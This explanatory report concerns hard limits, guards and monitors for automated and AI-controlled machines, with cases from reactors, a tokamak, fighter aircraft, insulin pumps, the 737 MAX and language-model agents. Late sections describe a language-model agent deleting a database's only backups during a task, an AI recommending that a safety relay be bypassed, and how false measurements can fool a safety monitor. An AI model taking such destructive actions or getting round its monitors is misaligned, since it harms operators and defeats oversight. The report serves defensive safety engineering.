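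The two camps disagree more about how far to rely on the evidence than about the evidence itself. A measured error rate of 1 in 1,000 is useful, and for some uses it is enough. But it cannot support a claim of one in a billion, and it no longer applies once the inputs change or someone retrains the model. For the tank, the case for understanding is clearly stronger, because a thermometer and a relay are easy to understand and the AI system's error rate hardly matters.

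It is harder to apply to a car, whose guard has to recognise pedestrians and so may need AI as well. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and suggest using several different systems to check one another. But engineers can't assume that those systems fail independently. If two camera networks each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the rate at which both miss the same pedestrian could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. To support the lower figure by testing, engineers would need about three million independent, correctly labelled scenes, and would have to repeat the test whenever they retrained either network.

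## What have trials in reactors, fusion machines, aircraft and medicine shown?

The tank's numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence of how well limits work around real machines. Five trials provide some evidence. In each, an automatic system controlled equipment that could do damage, or a simulation of such equipment, within limits set by engineers.

### Did AI control Purdue's reactor?

PUR-1 is a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. POWER Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets ‘Unprecedented’ NRC License* gives its thermal power as 12 kW, about half that of a typical home boiler. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports that a team in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power over a network, without anyone on site moving a control rod by hand.

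The team started with an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), which ran in a simulation of the reactor's physics. The announcement does not make clear whether this model ever moved the real rod. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) describes the power changes as remote and automatic, which would be true with or without AI. The evidence is therefore firm only for the ordinary loop.

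*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Purdue, does not settle the question. It describes a digital twin, a software model that stays in step with the reactor, and lists three types of controller that can move the rod, one of them learned. But in the longest test, the twin only advised. Operators moved the rods, and AI models helped to predict what the reactor would do. The test twice took the reactor from zero power to 10%, then 65%, and back to zero.

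The physical arrangement limits any controller, learned or not:

- **A separate rod.** The twin's commands go only to an auxiliary rod on a test rig in the reactor pool. They cannot reach the reactor's three control rods, because the link from the reactor's control system carries data in one direction only.
- **A weak rod.** The auxiliary rod has only a small effect on the nuclear reaction.
- **An automatic trip.** According to Curtiss-Wright, which describes the digital control system in its sales material, the reactor shuts down automatically if certain measurements go too high. Idaho National Laboratory says these safety controls "always have the final say".

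Theos and colleagues calculate that about 0.75% of the neutrons in PUR-1 appear after a delay, which slows changes in power enough for people and machines to control them. If a rod could add more than this to the reaction, the reactor could run away on the other neutrons alone, which live for a ten-thousandth of a second or less. If the rod's full travel adds less than this, no sequence of commands to it can push a steady reactor past that point, so the rod's weakness is a capability bound, like that of the tank's heater.

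Purdue's software also contains limits, but they are less independent. One of the three controllers plans its own movements within limits on power and how fast it may change, so a fault in the controller could affect both the plan and the limits. Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the Purdue work, presented another design in which rules first restrict the available actions. A learned model then forecasts the result of each remaining action, and the system rules out any forecast to violate a safety constraint. This resembles a shield, but it can block a dangerous action only if the forecast is right.

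In Theos and colleagues' test, the twin's predictions of reactor power differed from the measurements by 9.2% on average. If a guard's forecasts were 9.2% too low, it would have to refuse any action with a forecast above about 10.9 kW to keep power within a 12 kW limit. Larger errors would require a wider margin.

Sensors and communications caused difficulties too. Reflections from nearby objects interfered with the ultrasonic sensor that measures the auxiliary rod's position. The team moved the sensor and averaged its readings over time, which makes them steadier but delays them, so a guard that used them would need a larger allowance for delay. Encrypted communication took 390 milliseconds of the one second available for each cycle, but the main calculations still finished in time.

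Idaho National Laboratory gives no figures for how steadily the automatic loop held the power or how often the reactor's protection acted. It also doesn't describe any test in which a controller deliberately sent bad commands.

However, PUR-1 has exceeded a limit before, under human control. The website Campus Alert Archive reports that the reactor ran above its licensed 12 kW on several occasions between October 2019 and September 2020, while operators believed it was running at 4 kW. The extra power was far too low to damage the fuel, but any guard that relied on the same measurement would also register only a third of the true power. A trip set at 12 kW would not act until the reactor reached 36 kW. The US regulator also cited the university for failing to carry out proper surveillance tests, which should reveal such an error.

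### Control in milliseconds on a fusion machine

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. Instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds. PACMAN, a software framework from Princeton, lets machine-learning models respond to them on DIII-D, a working tokamak in San Diego. The work appeared in the journal *Nuclear Fusion*, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026).

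An earlier version of *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments that differ in how much of the control was learned.

| Task | What was learned | What the system controlled | Model's run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target pressure and create layers that hold in heat | The choice of commands | Heating beams and microwaves | 0.8 ms |
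| Avoid tearing modes, which disrupt the magnetic field | A prediction of the instability | The aim of the microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms |
| Predict bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | The prediction | Nothing directly; a separate controller received the prediction | 0.2 ms |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Detection of the waves | Heating beams | 0.65 ms |
| Match target profiles of density and rotation | A model of the plasma's response | Heating beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms |

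The pressure experiment was the only one in which a neural network chose the commands itself. For tearing modes, the network estimated a probability and a simple rule chose the commands. When the probability rose above 10%, the rule turned one microwave source towards the threatened part of the plasma, and above 20% it added a second. Engineers can read and check such a rule even if they cannot explain the network's estimate.

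People set the goals, but they are too slow to correct individual commands. gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, quotes Rothstein as saying that a focused operator responds within seconds, while PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds. In one experiment the network predicted a tearing mode about 200 milliseconds ahead. Rothstein and colleagues estimate that moving the mirrors takes about 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma, so about half of the warning time would pass before the move had any effect.

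PACMAN limits its models in three ways. If an essential sensor reading is missing or faulty, the controller that needs it sends no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, the software blocks both and informs the operators. Every command must also stay within fixed minimum and maximum values, including those for beam power, gas valve voltage and mirror angle.

These caps are part of the same software framework as the models, so they are not fully independent. But the lower-level software that receives PACMAN's commands also has many of the same limits. This gives some protection if PACMAN's caps fail, provided the lower-level software does not share the fault.

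A cap on each command also leaves combinations unchecked. Beam power and gas flow could both be within their ranges and together still destabilise the plasma. The caps mainly protect the equipment, and plasma stability still depends on the models. That is acceptable on a research machine if the worst result is a failed experiment, but it would need a stronger justification on a power station.

The rule about faulty sensors is also weaker than a hard stop. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest that a future version could instead shut the plasma down in a planned sequence. On the tank, sending no new command could leave the heater at full power if that was the last setting.

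Some events are too fast even for PACMAN. The plasma can lose its vertical position and collapse in less than a millisecond, so Rothstein and colleagues consider the framework unsuitable for preventing this, and other equipment has to deal with it.

The reported results mostly show whether the models ran in time and achieved their aims. Rothstein and colleagues count four experiments as successes besides the five they describe, but do not report how often the caps changed a command or a sensor fault stopped one.

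Such counts would help because the models can change quickly. According to gHale, the first model took months to install and the second took a couple of days, and Rothstein hopes to install retrained models from one week to the next. Operators can change the weights of the wave detector during an experiment. Good behaviour by last week's model is weak evidence about this week's, but a record of how the limits performed would still apply.

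### Zero unsafe time on a simulated power reactor

Researchers can use a simulator to try disturbances that would be too dangerous on a working plant. *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control* (Ibrahim and Lim, 2025) describes simulator tests of a learned controller for a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor. The controller operates the valve that admits steam to the turbine so that the plant's output follows electricity demand.

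Ibrahim and Lim trained the controller by reinforcement learning in five stages, advancing it only after a set of test runs with no safety violations. They then compared it with two conventional controllers, which they had tuned carefully to provide a strong baseline. For all three controllers, the simulator limited valve movement to 15% of the valve's range per second, so the valve needed almost seven seconds to open fully.

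A controller passed only if it met every condition in every scenario. The best known condition was zero unsafe time, meaning the fuel never got too hot, the turbine never spun too fast and the grid frequency never left its permitted band. Other conditions limited how severe a disturbance became and how badly the plant followed demand.

The scenarios included a gradual rise in demand, a sudden jump, noisy sensors, drifting plant conditions, a series of faults, and several disturbances at once. The learned controller passed them all, while both conventional controllers failed in some of the most severe cases. Where all three stayed safe, the learned controller followed demand more closely and moved the valve less.

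If a controller breaks one of these pass marks, the simulated run ends and the controller fails. The pass marks are not hard limits, because no guard steps in, no fallback controller takes over and no operator can override the AI. The framework is used to judge whether a controller is good enough to use, and a real plant would still need a separate system to stop the controller.

The test design depends heavily on repeatability. Ibrahim and Lim removed all random variation, and even the sensor noise followed a fixed pattern. One run of each scenario was enough, because a second would give the same result. They also tried three random seeds, but kept those results out of the pass-or-fail decision.

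This shows that the controller handles those disturbances, but not that it would handle a slightly larger jump in demand or one that started at a different moment. As Adelard warned, an AI component can fail between two points where it passes. Ibrahim and Lim chose the eight scenarios deliberately, so they are not a random sample of the disturbances a plant would meet. Even with a random sample, eight passes would show with 95% confidence only that the controller fails in fewer than about 31% of such cases.

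The simulated reactor is also much simpler than a real one. In a real pressurised-water reactor, drawing more steam cools the water returning to the core, which normally raises the reactor's power. Ibrahim and Lim set this feedback to zero to isolate the controller's behaviour. Their equations for the reactor's power and temperatures also leave out the valve's position, so no valve command could affect the simulated fuel temperature. Zero unsafe time can therefore be evidence of how well the controllers managed the turbine and the grid, but not of whether they kept the fuel cool.

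### A fighter aircraft with a pilot ready to take over

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight-control software. It can imitate other aircraft, so it already had a way to contain software that might behave unexpectedly. If the aircraft goes beyond set limits, the experimental system disconnects and a safety pilot on board takes over using the ordinary F-16 controls, which serve as the fallback controller. The pilot can also disconnect the system at any time. The machines in the other trials are uncrewed, so they have no safety pilot.

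The American defence research agency DARPA described the best-known trial in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). Between December 2022 and September 2023, machine-learning agents flew a test aircraft on 21 flights. The later flights included mock dogfights against a human pilot in an F-16, though DARPA did not announce who won. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 m) of each other at 1,200 mph. Safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights.

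The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same system. Changing the software between flights is a sensible way to develop an aircraft, but a flight in December is little evidence of the reliability of software that the team rewrote the following spring. Even if the software had stayed the same and no pilot had disconnected it, 21 flights would show only that the chance of a disconnection was below about 13% per flight.

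Flights in which the safety pilot never has to intervene don't show that intervention would work when two aircraft are 2,000 feet apart. Closing at 1,200 mph, they would meet in just over a second. Protection at that range has to come from an automatic limit or from rules that keep the aircraft farther apart.

In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let a similar AI agent fly a Gripen E fighter on three test flights, again with a pilot on board. The US Air Force has also begun to fly uncrewed fighters, including the YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025. It has no cockpit, so a safety pilot cannot take the controls, and a remote operator depends on a radio link that may fail. The aircraft itself therefore has to detect that something is wrong and reach a safe state.

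### Insulin pumps that stop themselves

Automatic insulin delivery has been used far more than the other four systems. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. Too much insulin can lower a person's glucose until they lose consciousness or die. Too little lets glucose rise, which damages the body over years and can become an emergency within hours.

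Control-IQ, made by the American company Tandem, is a typical example. Its control algorithm is a fixed set of calculations, not a trained neural network. It predicts glucose half an hour ahead and stops the background supply of insulin if the prediction is below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low glucose. If the prediction is above 180 mg/dL, it can give an extra dose, at most once an hour. This dose is only 60% of the calculated amount and never more than 6 units. The user can give additional doses, switch the automation off or disconnect the pump.

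Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this system in *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*. The trial lasted 13 weeks and included 319 people, about two-thirds of whom used the automatic system. In that group, glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL 48% of the time before the trial and 64% during it. In the comparison group, the figure rose from 51% to 52%. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gain was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day.

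The trial gives good evidence that the automatic system is beneficial, but only a loose upper limit on rare harm. One person had a severe episode of low glucose during about 54 person-years of use, so the trial shows with 95% confidence only that such episodes occur fewer than about 9 times per 100 person-years.

That trial tested the whole system, so it could not show how much the automatic stop contributed. Forlenza, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the stop alone in *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children With Type 1 Diabetes*. Their pump cut off background insulin when it predicted that glucose would fall below 80 mg/dL within half an hour, or when glucose was already below 70. It never gave extra insulin. Each of the 103 participants spent three weeks with the stop and three weeks without it.

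Typical time below 70 mg/dL was 2.6% with the stop and 3.2% without it, or about 37 minutes a day compared with 46. People still passed the limit with the stop. A pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered, which keeps lowering glucose for hours. The heat stored in the tank's heating element causes the same problem, but the delay with insulin is much longer and varies with meals, exercise and illness. Stopping delivery at a higher glucose level would leave more room, but would also cut off insulin more often when the person needed it.

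For that reason, stopping insulin delivery is safe only for a short time. Someone with type 1 diabetes who receives no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours. The pump in this trial resumed delivery as soon as glucose began to rise, and a hard limit prevented it from suspending delivery for more than two hours in any two-and-a-half-hour period.

A false alarm on the tank only interrupts heating, but a false alarm on an insulin pump can harm the person who depends on it. A glucose sensor that reads too low could make a pump withhold insulin from somebody who needs it. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave falsely low readings. Abbott had linked 736 serious injuries and seven deaths to the problem. Many people use these sensors without an automatic pump, so the figures do not measure the danger of automatic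 delivery. But they show why neither giving more insulin nor withholding it can be the safe response to every fault.

### How often did the systems reach their limits?

All five trials measured how well the automatic system did its job, whether that was holding power steady, stabilising a plasma, following demand, flying a dogfight or keeping glucose in range. There is much less evidence about the limits.

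| Trial | How often the system reached or passed its limits |
|---|---|
| PUR-1 | No figures for the automatic trial; under human control, the reactor exceeded its licensed power several times in 2019 and 2020 |
| PACMAN | No count of capped or blocked commands |
| Simulated power reactor | Never for the learned controller; sometimes for the conventional ones |
| X-62A | No safety pilot disconnected the AI during the dogfights |
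| Insulin pump with automatic stop | Glucose was typically below 70 mg/dL for about 37 minutes a day |

Engineers can learn most about the value of a limit from the insulin trial, because participants reached the limit so often and Forlenza and colleagues could compare results with and without the stop. There were no disconnections on the X-62A, which is encouraging evidence about the AI but doesn't show whether a disconnection would have worked in time. Likewise, a year in which the tank's relay never opened would not show that the relay still worked.

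A trial would therefore be much more informative if it reported how long the system ran, how often the guard acted, and how often the system passed a limit anyway. Where the guard rarely acts, engineers can create situations that require it to act. PACMAN already lets engineers replace the network's prediction with their own signal in the experiment on bursts from the plasma's edge, to check how the next controller responds. Feeding deliberately bad commands to the caps in the same way would test the limits without waiting for a model to fail.

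## When do hard limits fail to contain the system?

A better guard would prevent some failures of hard limits, but others come from the choice of limits or from what people do around the guard.

| Cause of failure | How it could happen on the tank | Would a better guard cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The limit applies to each action but not to the total | A timer allows one minute of full power per request, and the AI system keeps making requests | Yes, if it limits the temperature instead |
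| The guard's measurements are false | Someone tampers with the thermometers | Partly, because an attacker may still be able to force a stop |
| One cause affects the AI system and its protection | Bad maintenance advice from the AI system delays the tests of both the relay and the valve | Only if the guard does not depend on that advice |
| The danger is in a quantity nobody limited | The liquid gives off toxic fumes at 180 °C | No, until someone identifies the hazard |
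| Several bounded systems interact | Another system half-empties the tank | Yes, if it covers the combination |
| People widen the limit | The operator raises the trip setting to avoid stops | Partly, by causing fewer needless stops |
| The output is advice | A technician bypasses the relay because the AI system recommends it | Only if it also limits what the technician can do |

### When small permitted actions add up

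MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, did not use AI. The aircraft's large engines made the control column feel too light at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail.

Boeing originally limited each activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down trim system, to 0.6° of stabiliser movement, out of the 4.2° available in that direction. It later raised the limit to 2.5° at low speeds. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's accident investigation agency KNKT, explains that two activations at the new limit could move the stabiliser to its full nose-down limit if the pilots did not correct them. At the old limit, it would have taken seven.

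Nothing limited the number of activations. When the pilots used their electric switches to raise the nose, they also reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS could act again. Each correction by the pilots therefore gave the software a fresh allowance:

total movement = number of activations × (movement per activation − pilots' correction)

Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser by 2.5° and the pilots undo 90% of it. That leaves 0.25° each time, so 17 activations use up the 4.2°.

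On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a sensor read about 21° too high. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes more than 20 automatic nose-down movements within six minutes. The pilots countered each one, but not fully towards the end. KNKT reports that the first officer eventually pulled on the column with 103 pounds of force. Regulations allow a design to require at most 75 pounds, and only for a short time. All 189 people on board died. The second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157.

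Boeing had considered repeated activation during development. Its engineers and test pilots judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would cancel each movement. Boeing therefore classed an unwanted activation as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A more severe category would have required a more rigorous analysis and, KNKT concludes, should also have ruled out relying on a single sensor.

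The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), describes two changes to the limit. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and the pilots' switches no longer reset it. The software also disables MCAS if the stabiliser passes a set position, so that the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. The position limit is the more general remedy because it applies however many movements brought the stabiliser there. The relay on the tank likewise limits the temperature instead of the length of each burst of heating.

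### When the measurements are false

The revised MCAS also compares the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5°. With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot identify the faulty one. Switching off is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

Deliberate tampering is harder to handle than a broken sensor, because an attacker can choose false readings that look consistent. Suppose the tank has four thermometers and the liquid is at 195 °C. If an attacker makes two of them read 170 °C, the monitor receives two readings of 170 °C and two of 195 °C. It would receive the same readings if the liquid were at 170 °C and the attacker had set the other two to 195 °C. No software can distinguish these cases from the readings alone, so the monitor's designer must either risk an overheated tank or accept needless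 stops.

A fifth thermometer would solve the problem, because three correct readings would outnumber two false ones. In general, if an attacker can control *q* thermometers, the tank needs at least 2*q* + 1.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a more general version of this rule for systems whose sensors measure different things. The paper applies it to a mobile phone network in which a learned controller shares traffic between cells, the areas that base stations cover. A monitor switches control to a verified fallback if a cell is close to overload, but many of its measurements come from phones, which an attacker can own. Encryption does not solve this, because it can confirm who sent a reading but not whether the reading is true.

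The proof concerns a monitor that leaves the controller alone until the network is very close to its limit. Such a monitor can guarantee safety against an attacker who controls *q* measurements if, after any 2*q* measurements are removed, the rest are still enough to tell whether the network is safe. Otherwise, the attacker can make a safe network and an unsafe one look identical, provided the learned controller can push the network into the unsafe state.

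Al-Eryani tested this on a mathematical model of six cells in a ring, with six measurements from phones and two from counters inside the base stations. A cell is overloaded when its load differs from the target by 1 or more. The model could tolerate one false measurement, but the simulated attack controlled two. Five monitors responded as follows.

| Monitor's rule | Largest difference from target load | When the fallback took over |
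|---|---|---|
| Accept the explanation that the attacker prefers | 52.9 | Never |
| Find the best overall fit to the readings | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Hand over when the readings are ambiguous | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Work out every possible state, and hand over if any is too close to the limit | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| The same, but without allowing for the monitor's own delay | 18.5 | Step 18 |

Al-Eryani proves that when the measurements cannot determine the system's state, the best approach is to work out every possible state. This approach never misses a danger if the true state is among those considered, and it stops the controller less readily than a monitor that reacts to any ambiguity. In the last row, the monitor needs several successive readings to work out the state, so its answer is already out of date and it must allow for what could have happened since.

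Adding trustworthy measurements helps most. With three counters that phones could not influence, the model network could tolerate false readings from all six phone channels, because the counters alone were enough. Position also mattered, as two counters in neighbouring cells let the network tolerate two false measurements, but the same two placed far apart let it tolerate only one. Al-Eryani does not offer this as a general rule, because another layout could reverse it.

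An operator can also have the monitor check something simpler. The model could tolerate two false measurements if the only concern was overload in one particular cell, and three if the only concern was the total load. This is an improvement only if the operator can safely ignore whatever the monitor no longer checks.

These results assume measurements without random noise. With noise, the monitor will sometimes wrongly exclude the true state, and the rate of these errors limits how reliable the guarantee is. Even with perfect measurements, an attacker who can push the network close to its limit can force the fallback to take over at any time, which could be dangerous on a machine such as a ventilator.

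### When one cause defeats both the AI system and its protection

The 737 MAX relied mainly on its pilots for protection against a faulty MCAS, but the fault that set off MCAS also made their job harder. According to the NTSB, the same false sensor reading made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and triggered airspeed and altitude alerts. The pilots had to interpret these warnings while the nose repeatedly dropped.

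In Boeing's simulator tests, the testers moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the false reading that would cause the movement, so the test pilots never faced the other alerts that the reading would trigger. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem quickly and follow a procedure they had memorised. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew with the same fault switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. But KNKT reports that they took about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to switch it off, during which MCAS activated 12 times.

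Fault tests therefore need to start with the original cause. For the tank, an engineer should make the thermometer read wrongly and then check everything that uses the reading, including the technician's display. Turning the heater to full power tests the relay but does not show whether the technician would be misled.

*Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) argues that engineers should treat AI as a dependent failure mode, meaning they should not assume that an AI failure is unrelated to failures elsewhere in the plant. The paper offers no data or mathematical model of how strong the dependence is, but the tank example shows how it could arise.

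Suppose the AI system also schedules maintenance, and wrongly advises testing the relay and the relief valve every ten years instead of every year. A relay that breaks once in 100 years would then be broken about 5% of the time, instead of 0.5%. If the valve's chance of failure also rises tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, one unsafe request a year leads to:

1 × 5/100 × 1/10 = 5 overheatings per 1,000 years

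This is 100 times the operator's target. The relay and the valve still share no parts, but they now depend on the same advice.

Valiaveedu proposes "Guardian Angels", separate systems with predictable behaviour that take over as risk rises, such as a reactor's protection system and its emergency diesel generators. The proposal is sound if something other than the AI system measures the risk. In another of the paper's examples, a ship's AI system mistakes an iceberg for floating debris and speeds up. A guard that used the same classification would do nothing, but one that measured the distance to any large object could still slow the ship. For the tank, the remedy is to put the yearly tests on a schedule that the AI system cannot change.

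### When the danger is in something nobody limited

If the liquid gives off toxic fumes at 180 °C, the AI system can poison the technician while staying inside its permitted band of 150 to 185 °C. The relay is working correctly, and making it faster or more reliable would not help.

An AI system that optimises one quantity may push others to unusual values. Suppose electricity is cheap at night, and the system learns to heat a plant's tank of liquid to 185 °C before dawn and let it cool to 150 °C by evening. The hard limits allow every temperature in that range, but the tank's metal expands and contracts each day, and a weld may crack after a few years. The plant's long safety record would be poor evidence about this daily cycle if it came from a thermostat that held the temperature steady, because steady operation would never have revealed the problem.

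Valiaveedu lists failure to set a limit as a separate fault from failure to keep within one. The paper adds that some limits have to change with conditions, such as the state of the sea around an autonomous ship. A fixed speed limit might be safe in calm water but too high in a storm.

Hazard analysis is the main remedy. An engineer can reduce the risk from hazards the analysis misses by keeping the AI system close to the plant's past operating patterns, for example by limiting how far the temperature may swing in a day, although this gives up some of the savings. Capability bounds can also prevent harm that nobody predicted. A heater too weak to bring the liquid to 180 °C would prevent the fumes even if the engineer chose it only to prevent overheating, but it might not prevent the cracked weld.

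### When bounded systems interact

Suppose a second AI system controls how much liquid leaves the tank, and its engineers have shown that any level from half full to full is safe for the pump. If that system drains the tank to half full, the relay's setting of 191 °C becomes too high, even though both AI systems have stayed within their limits.

MCAS had similar problems with the equipment around it. It was reasonable to let pilots correct the stabiliser with their switches, and to reset MCAS afterwards if they had fully corrected it. Together, these design choices allowed MCAS to activate repeatedly.

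MCAS also conflicted with an older guard. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column automatically interrupted any electric movement of the stabiliser that would push the nose down. MCAS had to push the nose down while pilots were pulling back, so Boeing disabled that protection whenever MCAS was active. Pilots' natural reaction of pulling back then no longer stopped the movement.

An international panel that reviewed the 737 MAX's certification recommended evaluating every change in the context of the whole aircraft, together with its pilots and maintenance crew. The FAA said it had examined interactions between systems before allowing the aircraft to fly again, but it left the wider recommendation for future policy.

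Such analysis grows quickly with the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, not counting groups of three or more. Engineers can reduce the work by separating systems that do not need to affect one another. Where systems must interact, a guard can limit their combined effect. The level gauge described earlier would do this whether the low level came from the second AI system, a leak or a technician who opened the wrong valve.

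### When people widen the limits

Every stop has drawbacks, and people notice them more often than they see the accidents a limit prevents. Waymo, for example, reduced human checks after the San Francisco power cut. That change may be justified, but ordinary experience can make a dangerous change look safe.

Suppose the tank's relay keeps interrupting production, so the operator raises its setting from 191 °C in steps of 2 °C. The heater is usually at half power when the relay opens, and the thermometer is usually accurate, so the liquid usually rises only 3.5 °C above the setting. In the worst case, it rises 9 °C above the setting.

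| Trip setting | Usual peak temperature | Worst-case peak temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 191 °C | 194.5 °C | 200 °C |
| 193 °C | 196.5 °C | 202 °C |
| 195 °C | 198.5 °C | 204 °C |

At 193 °C, the tank already depends on the relief valve in the worst case. After a year at that setting, the operator may have dozens of records of the liquid peaking below 197 °C, and may conclude from them that there is room for another increase. None of those records covers full power combined with a thermometer that reads too low, which the original setting allowed for.

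Boeing also raised the limit on MCAS, more than quadrupling it because flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more stabiliser movement at low speeds. KNKT found that Boeing reviewed its hazard assessment after the change but did not update the safety assessment of the stabiliser. The FAA's flight-control specialists may therefore not have known about the higher limit.

An operator can guard against this by recording the calculation behind each limit and repeating it before any change. Someone who is not responsible for production should approve the result, and a temporary increase should expire automatically. Better equipment can reduce the pressure to widen limits. If faulty readings cause most of the stops, three thermometers with a two-out-of-three vote would prevent many of them without moving the trip setting. The pressure will remain if the process works better at a higher temperature.

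### When the output is advice

If the tank's AI system reports that the relay is faulty and recommends a bypass, a technician may fit one. Limiting the length or format of the message would not prevent this, because the danger depends on what the technician can do after reading it.

The remedy for the tank is to limit the technician's actions as well. A locked relay cabinet, a second person's approval and a heater that stays off during any bypass would all work, whether the bad idea came from an AI system or from a colleague. The technician also needs information that does not pass through the AI system, such as the reading on a separate wall thermometer.

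These remedies are much harder to apply when the decision depends on judgement. Public debate about AI and nuclear weapons has focused on keeping a person in control of any decision to use the weapons. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that this is important but not enough. AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and other work that can shape how leaders interpret a warning. If leaders rely on AI assessments, or have too little time to decide without them, it is unclear how much control they have.

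The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, calls for fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These independent, periodic reviews examine how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The organisation warns that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

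Such reviews may have limited value. A periodic review may be out of date soon after an operator replaces the AI model, and it finds weaknesses but does not prevent anything by itself. A rule that only a person may order a launch is also easier to state, and probably easier for rival countries to agree on, than rules about every analysis that might influence that person.

AI advice could also make a mistaken launch less likely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative acknowledges numerous close calls in earlier decades, and an AI system that correctly identified a false alarm might help prevent another. To weigh that benefit against the risk of persuasive but wrong advice, a government would need to know how often each occurs, and real nuclear crises are too rare for it to find out.

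The case for reviews is still strong, because no guard like the tank's relay is available. There is no simple measurement of whether a decision to launch is mistaken, as there is of whether the tank's liquid is too hot. Reviewers can at least find out where AI assessments enter the process, whether leaders can check them against independent evidence, and whether they would have time to do so.

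## Can language-model agents be bounded in the same way?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so that the text it writes can run a program, send a message or change a setting on a machine. Engineers can limit what the agent can reach as firmly as they limit the tank's heater. Limiting what it does with that access is much harder, because whether a command does harm often depends on its context.

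Suppose an agent manages the heated tank's outlet valve. It reads alarms, logs and instruments, then proposes a valve opening to the plant controller, a conventional program that accepts only values from 0 to 40%. At 20%, the outflow matches the inflow. At 40%, a full tank drains to half in an hour, and any level below that would damage the pump.

### What changes when the output is text?

The argument for bounding the heater began with a list of every possible output. Nobody can list everything a language model might write, and the same prompt may produce different text next time. But the controller accepts only a number from 0 to 40, so the valve doesn't move if the agent sends a program, a paragraph of advice or the value 75%. The list of outputs that can affect the plant is therefore still short, provided the agent has no other route to it.

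Keeping each setting within a fixed range does not rule out dangerous sequences of settings. For example, a valve opening of 40% is harmless for ten minutes but damages the pump if held for more than an hour. A permitted value can also be useless. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a valid temperature target that a plant cannot reach because its cooling is already at full capacity.

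Many agents work where there is no level or temperature to limit. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, describe an agent that has to free disk space for a database. It misunderstands the name of a backup folder called "active" and deletes the only copies that could restore the database. The command is correctly written and the agent has permission to run it. A cap on the amount of data deleted would not help much, because worthless files can be just as large.

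Adding a tool can also make an unchanged model more dangerous. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, points out that a response may be harmless as advice but consequential when it directly starts a payment or changes a database.

### Limits that need no judgement about meaning

A conventional program can enforce some limits without interpreting the agent's text, and an engineer can test those limits much as they would test a relay.

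| Limit | On the valve agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Its account can change this valve and nothing else | It chooses a bad opening |
| Read-only access | It can read the instruments, but a technician sets the valve | The technician follows bad advice |
| Network isolation | It cannot reach the internet or the heater's relay | It misuses the valve |
| Rate cap | The opening changes by at most 2 percentage points every ten minutes | The tank drains more slowly |
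| Spending or total cap | The valve releases at most a set volume per shift | The plant needs to release more in an emergency |
| Approval of irreversible steps | A technician must approve any release to the sewer | The technician approves without checking |
| Trial on a simulated plant | Software predicts the tank's level before the valve moves | The prediction is wrong or too short |

The last two limits, human approval and simulation, are only partly exact. Software can reliably block a release until someone approves it, but the approval is a judgement. He and Yu warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve carelessly, so an operator should require approval for only a few steps. Similarly, the test applied in a simulation is fixed, but the prediction it checks may be wrong.

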